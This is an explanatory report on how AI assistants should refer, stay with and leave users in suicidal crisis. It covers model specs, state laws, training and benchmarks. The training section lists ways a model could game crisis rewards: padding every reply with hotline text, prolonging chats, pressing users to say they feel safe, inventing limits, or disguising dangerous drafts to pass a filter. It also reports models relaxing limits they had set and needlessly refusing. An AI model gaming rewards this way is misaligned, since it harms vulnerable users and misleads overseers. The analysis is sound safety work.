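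Dana might also misunderstand the warning that OpenAI "may" notify Jo. If she took it to mean that Jo was coming, she could wait for an alert that the reviewers had decided not to send. OpenAI's descriptions don't include telling the user what the reviewers decided. Telling her would take little effort, and Dana would then know that she still had to text Jo herself.

The feature's larger limitation is that it protects only people who set it up beforehand. Dana had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts, and people who hide such thoughts for fear of being a burden may be the least likely to nominate anyone. An assistant can suggest nominating a trusted contact once the crisis has passed, but it can't assume the user has one when they first disclose suicidal thoughts.

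### Crowded lines, the police and privacy

A better referral could bring a crisis line more calls than it can answer. If 5% of the 1.35 million people in NPR's weekly estimate for ChatGPT called a helpline, that would be 67,500 calls a week from users of one product. On its helpline page, OpenAI advises users who find a line busy to keep trying, and to use text or chat while they wait.

Google is giving $30 million over three years to increase helplines' capacity worldwide. If each helpline conversation cost $50 (an invented figure), the money would pay for fewer than 4,000 a week. Companies that want referrals to work therefore have a reason to help pay for the people who answer, and to suggest friends, relatives and local services when a crisis line isn't the only suitable help.

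Fear of the police is harder to address because it has some basis. OpenAI's page says that helplines may break confidentiality when someone is in immediate, clear danger, but that this is rare. That may be true of callers in general, but US Lifeline counsellors sent help without the caller's collaboration in about a quarter of the imminent-risk calls. A user at high risk could reasonably feel misled if an assistant had told them only that such cases were rare.

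Before Dana calls, it's better for the assistant to tell her that counsellors usually try to agree on a plan with the caller but may send someone if they think the caller's life is in immediate danger, and that the rules differ between lines. Some people will decide not to call after hearing this, and the assistant can then suggest somebody else. A person who only finds out during the call may hang up and never trust a helpline again.

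A helper needs some information to be useful, but sending a whole transcript would pass on weeks of Dana's work emails along with what she said about the crisis. A company that built a live handoff should show her a short summary, let her edit it, and name the person or service that would receive it. If she refused to share the summary, the company could still connect her without it.

Consent given in advance is more difficult. Dana might have been happy to nominate Jo in March but might be horrified by the idea tonight, after a quarrel with her. OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, which respects a change of mind but also lets somebody cut off help when they most need it. On balance, OpenAI's choice seems right for adults, since few would nominate anyone if they couldn't undo it.

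Some users don't want to talk to a human. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists this as an unsolved problem. Kaveladze and colleagues would let these users keep talking to the assistant when they see it as the best help available to them. The assistant would also explain that trained people are more reliable and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects.

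### A reply to "I called and it didn't help"

Suppose Dana gets the hotline card at turn 30, calls the number, and returns at 12:15 to write "I called and it didn't help." Repeating the number would ignore what she has just said. Agreeing that hotlines are useless would repeat the alleged mistake in *Carrier*. A good reply might be:

> I'm sorry. You did something hard and didn't get the help you needed. Are you closer to acting on these thoughts than when we started talking? If you are, please ring the emergency number now and keep this chat open while you do. If not, could you move to a different room, away from the things you mentioned? Then let's finish the text to Jo, so that someone is with you tonight. When you're ready, I'd like to hear what went wrong on the call.

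In this reply, the assistant accepts her account of the call without judging crisis lines in general. It asks about her intent again and deals with the flat before the text. It doesn't promise always to be there, and it leaves the question about the call until last because Jo can help whatever the answer is.

The text to Jo should be hard to misread: "I'm having thoughts of suicide and I don't want to be on my own. Please ring me as soon as you see this." If Jo doesn't answer within a few minutes, Dana could ring her, or the assistant could ask who else might be awake.

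Whether another call is worth trying depends on what went wrong with the last one. If nobody answered, Dana could try a text line while she waits for Jo. If the counsellor was cold or the line went dead, a different service might work better, and the short summary would save her from explaining everything again. OpenAI's helpline page suggests that someone nervous about a second attempt open with "I've never done this before. Can you help?" Dana could instead say that her last call went badly and ask the counsellor to take it slowly.

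If Dana is afraid that a counsellor will send the police, the assistant shouldn't promise that this won't happen. It can explain when it might, and help her choose someone she would be willing to talk to. If she refuses to talk to anyone else tonight but isn't in immediate danger, the assistant can continue with the safety plan and bring up Jo again a little later, perhaps by asking what she would want if Jo were the one awake and alone.

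## What should the written rules for a model say about leaving?

Whether Dana gets a reply like that depends partly on instructions her assistant's developer wrote. Several AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and some train their models to follow them. These documents cover how to recognise a crisis and point the user to help in far more detail than what to do next. The new state laws on chatbots have much the same gap.

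### OpenAI's rules on referring and staying

The fullest rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In the version of 27 October 2025, each rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule. A "user" rule is a default that either a business building on OpenAI's models or the person using the product can explicitly switch off.

OpenAI's root rule forbids the model to encourage self-harm. It also requires the model to tell people at risk that they aren't alone, and to urge them to get help at once if they are in imminent danger. It covers people who only hint at suicide, as Dana did at turn 5. But the instruction to "never change or quit the conversation" is in a separate user-level rule, so on a strict reading a business could override it and have the model give a crisis number and stop there. OpenAI may not intend this, because the root rule refers to the user-level guidance.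 The company also promises that customisation won't override user-level rules in ChatGPT, so the problem mostly affects products that other companies build.

The words about never quitting are the ones the Raines object to, and OpenAI kept them after the family sued.

OpenAI illustrates its rules with good and bad replies. When a user writes that they might kill themselves, OpenAI counts changing the subject as a violation. It also rejects a reply that says the model isn't a therapist and then gives a hotline, so its rules already discourage a bare cold referral. The good reply is much warmer and recommends a trusted person as well as two crisis services, but it doesn't invite the user to keep talking, which Judd and colleagues would have marked down. In another example, where the user asks about methods, the good reply refuses and then offers to listen.

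OpenAI's rules are less detailed about interruptions that come from outside the model. The company acknowledges that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, keeping "the newest and most relevant information", and that users may not know which parts the model can still access, but that passage doesn't require anyone to tell them. In an example about a stranger lurking outside the user's home, OpenAI marks "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as a violation. It labels the mistake "Overstepping", although the greater danger is that the user would wait for police nobody had called.

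The general rule that a model should "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict would be risky in a crisis. It makes sense when the action is deleting somebody's files, but a model that wrote nothing to Dana at turn 30 would be abandoning her. In conversations like hers, the default should be a short, safe reply.

OpenAI has revised the spec several times since. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, these principles have the model encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. OpenAI also has the model take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", whose title suggests a firmer rule against invented handoffs.

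Another version followed on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz compared the new version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The rules on crises have therefore probably survived in some form, though their wording may have changed.

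OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Good judgement would help with much of what Dana needs, but a model can't warn her about a usage cap unless someone has told it the cap exists.

### Other companies and the call for a shared standard

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets minimum protections that businesses using Claude can't remove. Claude must point people to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk. It must also tell people what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. This second duty is a modest rule about leaving. It would rule out ignoring Dana's request at turn 30 without explanation, but it wouldn't help her if a usage cap ended the session.

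Saltz and Leibowicz compared the policies of other large companies as of February 2026. Google's policy covers what happens after a disclosure, but only by requiring the assistant to show crisis results and not continue the conversation. Meta gives outside developers a classifier that can block replies encouraging suicide or self-harm, and lets them decide whether to use it. xAI prohibits its model from promoting harm to the user's life. DeepSeek's terms of use didn't mention self-harm. As Saltz and Leibowicz summarise them, none of the policies includes warning the user before a limit, briefing the next model or resuming the following day.

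Character.AI gave a month's notice before it ended open-ended chat for minors, which was unusually long and closer to what a doctor gives when closing a practice. A teenager in crisis on the last day would still have needed somebody else to turn to.

Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices. More than 50 clinicians, researchers, company staff and people with experience of suicide or self-harm attended. Participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. They wanted shared best practices for before, during and after a crisis, and a neutral third party that could store sensitive conversations for researchers to study.

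The primer is a starting point for a standard on leaving, but it doesn't set one. Its list of issues the industry hasn't agreed on includes when to escalate to human services, but not how an assistant should stop helping. It does usefully distinguish between the model, the product around it and the company's policies.

### What the state laws require

*AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that April, summarises California's existing law, SB 243, and a bill that would go further. New York and Illinois passed their own laws in 2025.

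| Law or bill | When someone discloses | After the referral | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The company must have a published protocol, including a notice that refers the user to crisis services | No requirement | Anyone whom a violation injures |
| New York's law on AI companions | The company must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services | No requirement | The state attorney general |
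| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | No referral requirement | No requirement | A state regulator |
| California's AB 1988, as introduced | The chatbot must show a warning with links to 988 | After a second disclosure within 72 hours, the chatbot must stop until a human has reviewed the case | Anyone whom a violation injures |

SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thinks can include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Suppose the law covers Dana's assistant. A company that replaced the reply at turn 30 with a hotline card would have met its duty to refer her. If the company had no such notice and she was injured as a result, she could sue for the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state each year, including how many referral notices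 they issued, which is much the same count OpenAI cited in *Raine*. Meeting a statute's minimum doesn't usually prove that a company took reasonable care, so Dana could also sue for negligent undertaking.

SB 243 also requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest breaks during very long sessions. These reminders are a sensible precaution against dependence, but somebody in the middle of making a safety plan could take one as a hint to leave. The company could have the assistant add that it would like to finish the plan first.

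Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, and a company could argue that a safety plan qualifies. A cautious company might instead stop its assistant from writing safety plans at all. If its filter recognised a plan only once it was half written, the law would have helped cause the kind of interruption that leaves Dana worst off.

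AB 1988 addresses what happens after the referral, but it would serve Dana badly. The bill covers statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Her hint at turn 5 might not count, but her answer at turn 7, that she has been thinking about suicide for weeks, probably would. The assistant would then have to warn her that a second such statement would suspend the conversation. If she made one while answering the question about her immediate safety, the assistant would have to stop before they had begun the plan.

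The bill has some good features. It requires companies to judge statements in context, not by keywords alone, and forbids them to describe the pause as a punishment. A human moderator would also review the case, which none of the other three laws requires. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no deadline for that review, and the moderator may cancel the user's account. People also learn from the first warning which disclosures to avoid. The bill would fit the evidence better if the assistant could keep replying, under tight restrictions, until the moderator decides.

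### A candidate specification

A specification could fill these gaps with eight clauses. They would apply to the whole product, including its filters and limits, once a user had disclosed a crisis and the assistant had begun to help.

1. Keep the disclosure, the user's latest answer about their safety, the plan and any promises in view, even if other old text has to go.
2. Postpone any limit you can. Otherwise, warn the user early enough to finish the most protective step.
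3. Decline a dangerous request, but respond to the person in the same message.
4. Never announce help that isn't coming, including your own help tomorrow.
5. Treat a referral as unfinished until the user has reached someone. If they turn it down, look for someone they would accept.
6. Before another model replies, give it a short note about the crisis.
7. When the user wants to leave, put anything important in one message and let them go. Ask again about their safety only if they seem to be in immediate danger.
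8. When the user returns, ask once how they are, offer to continue the unfinished step, and help with whatever they came for.

The support for these clauses varies a good deal.

| Clause | Main support | What rests on judgement | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the disclosure in view | The veteran's case, where the responder didn't follow up a disclosure | How long to keep it | The model while the text fits, then the product |
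| Warn before a limit | The medical duty to give notice, and reasonable care in tort law | How early to warn | The product |
| Decline without leaving | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own instructions | How much to say to someone who keeps asking | The model, unless a filter replaces its reply |
| Never announce false help | *De Long*, where a caller heard that help was on its way | Very little | The model for its own words, the product for stock messages |
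| Complete the referral | Crisis lines' practice of checking that help has arrived | How often to raise it again | Mostly the model, with a working directory |
| Brief the next model | The medical duty to help transfer care | What the note should contain | The product |
| Let the user go | The experiment on manipulative replies to goodbyes | When danger justifies another question | The model |
| Resume on return | Trials of follow-up calls, though only weakly | Nearly all of it | The model, if the product has memory |

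The medical duties come from relationships that an assistant doesn't have with its users, so they support the clauses only by analogy. The clause on false help has the strongest basis, because it requires only honesty and *De Long* supports it.

Some further evidence supports completing a referral. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study of adolescents with depression and anxiety, which found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. The study took place in a children's clinic with mental health staff on site, so the next helper may have been nearby. It also reported a correlation, and clinicians may have given warm handoffs to the families keenest on treatment. The study supports asking Dana whether Jo has answered, but it doesn't show how much that would help.

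### Warnings and briefing notes

According to OpenAI's release notes from late 2025, its coding tool Codex offers programmers a smaller model when they reach 90% of their five-hour usage limit, so that they can "work longer without interruptions". An assistant could do the same for a person in crisis, but a percentage is a poor trigger because 90% of a 100-reply limit leaves ten replies, while 90% of a 20-reply limit leaves only two.

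A fixed number of replies would be safer. Dana needs to make the flat safer, write to Jo and find out whether Jo has answered, which might take seven or eight replies. Ten would be a reasonable first guess. But a countdown could make a frightened person feel rushed, so postponing the limit is better when the company can do it.

Changes of model are routine. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to the release notes. That month the company also began moving paying users to a smaller model when they reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The new model could easily miss the crisis among Dana's work emails, so a useful note might be:

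> At about 11:40 p.m. the user said she has had suicidal thoughts for weeks and that tonight is worse. She is alone and has told nobody else. She said she didn't expect to act within the hour, but she should be asked again. There are still things in the flat she would be safer without. She is ready to text her sister, Jo. We promised to help her write the text and then make the flat safer.

The note contains what Dana said and when, without rating her risk. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some clinicians question such ratings because a person labelled low-risk may act soon afterwards, and one labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress. The veteran in the crisis-line case had a fairly low rating. A model that read "moderate risk" in a note might not ask the question that would show the rating was out of date.

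The note also records the promise about Jo, which OpenAI's safety summaries may leave out. But Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory may carry delusions from one conversation to the next and deepen a user's dependence. If Michael Lines's assistant had kept a note, it should have recorded that he *said* he was Jesus Christ, along with any sign of danger. It should not have stored the belief as a fact about him or saved intimate phrases to use the next day.

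### When the clauses conflict

Many of the new examples in OpenAI's spec have "overdetermined answers", as Mowshowitz complains, and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A specification for crises needs hard examples because its clauses will sometimes conflict.

Suppose Dana writes at turn 15, "Please forget I told you any of this." Taking the disclosure into account would protect her, but she has good reason to want control over it. The assistant can't honestly claim to have forgotten something that is still in the thread. It could tell her that it will keep the disclosure in mind while they talk tonight, because she may be in danger, and that she can stop it from appearing in later chats. The product would then have to ensure that deletion works. This compromise gives up some safety the next day, but people who expect an assistant to overrule them may not confide in it again.

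Businesses that build on a model will also want to turn off some of these rules. A bank, for example, may reasonably decide that its customer service assistant shouldn't write safety plans. The specification should let the bank limit what the assistant starts, as long as the assistant still refers users to emergency help, but it shouldn't let the bank make the assistant abandon a plan halfway through. This follows the tort rule that a duty extends only as far as the help someone has undertaken to give. In OpenAI's system, staying would be a default that the bank could override until the assistant began to help, and after that a root rule that it couldn't.

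A company's lawyers may advise against publishing any of these rules. If the cap ended Dana's session without warning, her lawyers could use the warning clause to show what the company had committed to do. This is a real risk, and it gives companies a reason to keep their rules vague. But SB 243 already requires the companies it covers to publish their crisis protocols, and a company that follows the clauses will face fewer claims from abandoned users. Engineers can also build very little from a vague rule.

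### Dana's night under the clauses

If the cap is due to end the session before turn 30 and the company can't postpone it, the product notifies the assistant at turn 10, as it is about to propose the safety plan, that ten replies remain. The assistant tells Dana about the limit, suggests starting with the things in the flat and then writing to Jo, and leaves the list of warning signs until later. It also gives her a crisis number in case Jo is asleep. By turn 28, Dana has moved to another room, away from the things she mentioned, and Jo has replied that she is on her way. The cap still ends the session, but this is no longer abandonment, because Dana had notice and Jo is coming.

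At the context limit, the product keeps the full briefing note and drops old work emails instead. If another model takes over, it reads the note and begins with the text to Jo. The model doesn't refuse over the phrase that triggered a refusal, since nothing in Dana's request is dangerous. If a filter flags her message anyway, the product shows the hotline card beneath the reply. The company's engineers have to make all these changes, except that the model itself decides not to refuse.

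A sudden outage would defeat the warning clause, which is another reason to deal with the flat first.

At nine the next morning, Dana opens the thread again and asks for the email to her manager. The assistant could reply:

> Good morning. How are you after last night? We didn't finish your safety plan, and we can go back to it now or later today. Here's a draft of the email.

If she answers that the night was bad and the thoughts are still there, the email can wait. If she only asks for a shorter second paragraph, the assistant should shorten it and leave the offer open. Someone who confided in an assistant because she didn't want to be treated as a patient may stop using it if it asks about suicide every time she makes a request. No trial has tested how often an assistant should ask, so asking once is a judgement.

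## How could a model be trained to stay, refer and leave well?

A company that adopted the eight clauses would still need a model that follows them. Developers can only change what a language model tends to write, by training it on good examples, rewarding good replies, or giving it instructions each time somebody uses it. They can't write a rule about Jo into the model as they would into ordinary software.

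### From a clinician's reply to a trained model

The simplest method is to have clinicians write the replies they want the model to give. Training then makes the model more likely to produce similar words after similar messages. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update to ChatGPT by writing ideal replies, rating the model's own replies or advising on policy. But clinicians can write only a limited number of examples, and an ideal reply doesn't show the model which mistakes to avoid.

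In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them, often against a *rubric*, a list of things a good reply should and shouldn't do. Over many rounds, training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. Anthropic rewards Claude for replies that fit people's stated preferences and the company's view of Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts on sensitive conversations.

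A rubric can't be much more precise than the experts it relies on. The clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If every reply had one correct rating and two clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, 74% agreement would mean each was right about 85% of the time. A model that scores above 90% on such a rubric may therefore match one company's view of good care more closely than clinicians match each other's views.

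Training can also reward a model for staying with the user while refusing a dangerous request. Under the "safe completions" approach, a grader judges how safe and useful the reply is, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the user is dangerous. Suppose the grader multiplies a safety score by a usefulness score, both between 0 and 1, and a frightened user asks for something dangerous. Using invented scores, a full answer might get 0 × 1 = 0, and a flat refusal 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous part, asks about the user's safety and helps them contact a friend might get 1 × 0.7 = 0.7.

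The product adds run-time instructions to the text that the model reads before it replies. They don't change the model itself, so a company can revise them in a day. They are also well suited to experiments, because researchers can give the same model different instructions and compare the results.

### Labels compared with a protocol

Goel and colleagues ran that experiment on eight models in an October 2026 study. The models replied to 1,504 real posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a social media collection used to train self-harm detectors, and 243 from X that annotators had marked as self-harm.

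Each model answered under four conditions. In the first, it got only the post and a general instruction to be kind and helpful. In the second, it also got labels describing the post. For Reddit posts, the labels were themes a classifier had detected, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other collections, they were human annotations about self-harm. In the third, the model got a protocol written with clinicians but no labels, and in the fourth, it got both the protocol and the labels.

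The protocol distinguishes three levels of concern. At the highest, the model should write fewer than about 150 words. It should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and crisis numbers, and urge them to contact someone they trust who can be with them. It should end by asking whether they are safe and can reach any of this help. The model must never claim that it has contacted anyone.

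A separate AI model then graded the replies without being told which model had written them or under which condition. It recorded whether each reply engaged with the person and checked it for 29 possible faults, including missed signs of danger, inaccurate information and agreement with harmful beliefs. For the Reddit posts, the table gives the percentage of replies with at least one fault.

| Model | Post only | With labels | With protocol | With both |
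|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Labels alone made four of the eight models significantly worse on these posts and none significantly better, even though they reduced refusals. Given only the post, Llama-3.1-8B refused or otherwise failed to engage with 12.9% of the posts. Adding the labels lowered this to 1.2%, but many more of its replies contained faults. With the protocol alone, it failed to engage with 1.4%, and its faults almost disappeared. The protocol alone had a smaller effect on Phi-4-mini's failures to engage, which fell from 21.5% of the posts to 10.7%,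 but the protocol and labels together reduced them to 0.7%.

Labels had more mixed effects on the other two collections. They reduced MedGemma's share of faulty replies from 45.8% to 26.1% on posts from the self-harm collection, but raised Gemma-3-27B's from 24.3% to 67.4% on posts from X, mostly because the model gave inaccurate information, such as unsuitable support services. The protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and in all 24 when the model also had labels.

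One of the two exceptions was Gemini on the posts from X, where the protocol alone barely changed the fault rate (16.9% to 16.5%). Adding labels cut it to 2.1%. Without labels, the model had to determine the level of concern itself, and it may have treated some of these posts as ordinary. So a good detector is still useful, provided the model has a protocol for responding to its warnings. Goel and colleagues also found that suppressing models' general tendency to refuse made them engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer.

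This is a strong result for a change that is easy to make, but the grading standard somewhat favours the protocol. The protocol's instructions cover much of what the grader checks for, and a reply under 150 words has less room for mistakes. The grader was also an AI model. Clinicians on the research team reviewed the findings, but nobody tested whether the replies helped the people who had written the posts.

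The study covers only one reply to one post. Its crisis instructions would serve Dana badly at turn 30, because they tell the model to be a brief bridge to human help and to avoid coping exercises and problem-solving, which rules out most of a safety plan. If the product applied them at every turn, she would keep getting a warm version of the hotline card. A protocol for a longer conversation would need separate instructions for continuing a plan, checking on a referral and saying goodbye.

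### What developers have reported

In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that replies in actual use fell short of its standard 65% less often than before. The company had picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary chats.

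All three measures improved, which is encouraging, but they track the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and that isn't always a good exit. In a sample reply about emotional reliance, the model encourages the user to value other people but also writes "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". Training on such replies teaches a model to promise constant availability, which a product with a usage cap can't provide.

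Later models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies and a grader checks each one. On self-harm, 84.2% of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies complied with policy. The figure rose to 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 92.4% and 91.3% for the next two releases, which OpenAI considers largely comparable. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, and OpenAI tested the models without the product's other safeguards. But the grader checked only whether a reply was unsafe, so a reply giving only a phone number would probably have passed.

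Anthropic has also reported gains from training. In December 2025, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test scenarios on suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran those tests without the standing instructions it gives Claude in its own app.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, shows how much those instructions can matter. Without them, the model gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single risky messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. With them, that 60% rose to 94%. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points respectively, but the gap is too large to be chance. Earlier models also improved with the instructions. Opus 5, for example, went from 69% to 90%. Anthropic revises these tests between releases, so the 60% doesn't show that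 Fable 5.1 is worse than Opus 4.5.

The difference between 99.3% and 60% probably arises because some failures appear only in conversation, or because the longer test is stricter. Anthropic's reviewers noticed, across several subjects, that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Small errors adding up are a less likely explanation. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of going wrong, it would take about 73 replies for the chance of an error-free conversation to fall to 60%.

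They also found that it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and "mildly amplified" their bad experiences with crisis services, a milder form of what the *Carrier* complaint alleges. The replies still directed the user to human support, but Anthropic considered these remarks undesirable. Before launch, it changed the app's instructions to address this and other weaknesses, and said the change partly worked. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 earlier in the year, it had also dealt with most of a decline in performance on suicide and self-harm by updating the instructions.

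This is a sensible quick fix, but it protects only people who use Anthropic's app. A business that builds its own product on the model has to write similar instructions itself, as Anthropic encourages. If it doesn't, its users get something closer to the 60% version. Training good behaviour into the model would protect those users even if the business had never considered that they might be suicidal.

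A model can become safer without refusing more. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. The improvement extended to severe cases where the danger became clear only from the context. A model like that is less likely to refuse Dana's request at turn 30, but it will still stop replying when her free messages run out.

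### Why a good exit is hard to train

When a usage cap ends Dana's session, a grader has no reply to score at turn 30. The mistake came much earlier, when the assistant worked on the list of warning signs and the text to Jo before it addressed the flat. Each of those replies could have earned full marks, so a model rewarded for one reply at a time would not learn that the order was dangerous.

The model can't learn to prepare for a cap that never appears in its training. Training conversations usually stop after the last reply the developer wants to score, so leaving a plan half finished doesn't lower the model's score. Filtering can also be missing from the model's input, because a filter may remove a reply after the model has written it. If Dana then asks why the assistant won't help, the model may have nothing in its context that explains her question.

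The model may also change during a conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, as saying that the product may route a sensitive message to a different model, and that this happens message by message. One model could therefore write the promise about Jo, a second could reply to her next message, and the first could then return. Training each model on conversations it conducts alone gives it little practice at keeping promises made by another model.

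Good long examples are also scarce, although developers do test models on long conversations. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its difficult tests are typically very long and contain bad replies from older models. But testing whether a model can recover from earlier mistakes doesn't necessarily teach it how to end a conversation.

### Practising whole conversations

Developers can get around the shortage by having another model play the user. Black, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for the first interview between a psychiatrist and a patient in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They used reinforcement learning across many turns, so the model practised whole interviews, including taking a history, considering diagnoses and making an initial plan. In 127 scenarios that psychiatrists had checked, the trained model scored 0.706 on a clinical rubric, nearly double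 the original model's score. It did better in 76.7% of matched pairs, and the gains carried over to interviews where psychiatrists played the patients.

That is good evidence that a model can learn to conduct a long clinical conversation from simulated ones. It is weaker evidence about crises, because an intake interview has a clear purpose and the patient expects questions. Black and colleagues also found remaining safety problems and want outside safeguards and clinician supervision before anyone tests the system with real patients.

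In simulated crisis conversations, the simulator should sometimes cut the model off without warning and reward it according to whether the user is safer at that moment. With a 3% chance of a cutoff before each reply, the model would reach its fifth reply in 86% of conversations but its fifteenth in only 63%, so it should learn to deal with the flat early. Because it would learn this without any information about caps, the habit would also help in an outage.

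When a limit is known in advance, the product can add a line such as "ten replies remain" to the model's input. OpenAI's safety summaries are a partial precedent. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use notes that the product supplies, though those notes concern earlier signs of danger. Training would need to include the new line in ordinary chats as well as simulated crises. Otherwise, the model might treat any mention of a limit as a sign of danger and ask someone working on a spreadsheet about suicide. The product also has to send the line through a channel that users can't write to, or anyone could invent a limit or remove one.

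If a filter blocks a draft, the product could similarly tell the model and ask it for another reply before showing the user anything. Dana would then get an answer instead of only a hotline card. But if training rewards the model whenever its second draft gets past the filter, the model may learn to disguise dangerous content instead of removing it. A separate grader would have to check that the second draft is safe.

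### How a model could earn the reward without helping

Any reward for a good crisis conversation has to use something a grader can measure, and a model may find an easier way to score well on that measure than helping the user.

| What the reward counts | What the model might learn | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis numbers given | To put hotline text in every reply | Give credit once, and only if the service suits the user |
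| Invitations to go on talking | To keep the user in the chat | Deduct points for delaying someone who wants to leave |
| The user's statement that they feel safe | To press for that answer, then stop asking | Give the simulated user dangers they reveal only if asked well |
| Contact with a friend | To accept a vague "done" | Have the simulated friend sometimes misunderstand or not reply |
| Promises kept | To promise nothing | Also reward explaining what comes next |
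| A warning before a limit | To invent limits, or wind down too early | Compare the warning with the real limit and grade the step completed |

Adding hotline text to every reply is probably the easiest of these tricks for a model to learn. If a rubric gives a point each for a crisis number, a question about safety and a mention of a trusted person, the model can put all three in every reply. Over 12 replies, Dana would see the same number 12 times. But if the rubric gives credit only once, returning to the subject after she declines doesn't raise the model's score. Nepal and colleagues found that newer chatbots gave up on referrals sooner than older ones, though they didn't establish why. A better reward would give further credit for finding somebody else she might accept.

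OpenAI has corrected for a related problem in HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions. Longer answers have more chances to include whatever the rubric rewards, so a model can raise its score by writing more without being more useful. OpenAI now deducts about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. HealthBench isn't a crisis test, but in a crisis the same padding could make it harder for a frightened person to find the one step they need to take. A length penalty could also do harm in a crisis, because a model could shorten its answers by dropping the invitation to keep talking, as the model in Judd and colleagues' study often did.

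Rewarding the whole conversation can also encourage a model to prolong it. If each decent reply earns 0.8 points and training adds them up, a 40-reply conversation earns 32 points, while one that finishes the safety plan in 20 replies earns 16. The model would score higher by keeping Dana talking than by helping her get to Jo. Averaging the points removes that incentive, but then a model gains nothing by continuing after a good opening reply. It makes more sense to grade what has changed for the user by the end of the conversation, such as whether the flat is safer and whether Jo has answered, and to deduct points for harmful or manipulative replies.

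Another weakness is that simulated users may be easier to satisfy than real ones. A model could learn that a certain soothing phrase nearly always produces a reply saying the user feels better. Developers can reduce this risk by using several simulators, having clinicians play some of the users, and keeping one set of test conversations out of training. Clinicians should also read the highest-scoring conversations, because phrases that exploit the simulator would show up there.

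Ratings from real users wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who puts the phone down because a sister has arrived is unlikely to come back and rate the conversation, while someone still talking to the assistant at three in the morning may rate it highly. A company that trained on those ratings without correcting for the missing ones would train its model toward the second kind of conversation.

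## How can this behaviour be tested, and how well do current models do?

A developer who has trained a model on simulated crises needs a separate test to check whether the training worked, and outsiders need tests they can run themselves. Researchers have published many such tests, or *benchmarks*, since 2025. The results suggest that current models usually notice an obvious crisis and seldom write anything harmful, but often give incomplete help. None of the benchmarks described here deliberately cuts the assistant off partway, so they provide little evidence about exits.

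### How DistressBench scores a reply

DistressBench has a rubric for each of its 718 conversations, with 6,901 items in all. Each item describes one thing a good final reply should do or avoid, and a clinician assigned it 1 to 20 points based on its importance in that conversation. A model's score is the share of the total points it earns. Suppose a rubric has three items: naming a crisis line (15 points), suggesting something that would help the person calm down (10) and saying that the assistant isn't a clinician (5). A reply that misses only the second item earns 20 of the 30 points, or 67%.

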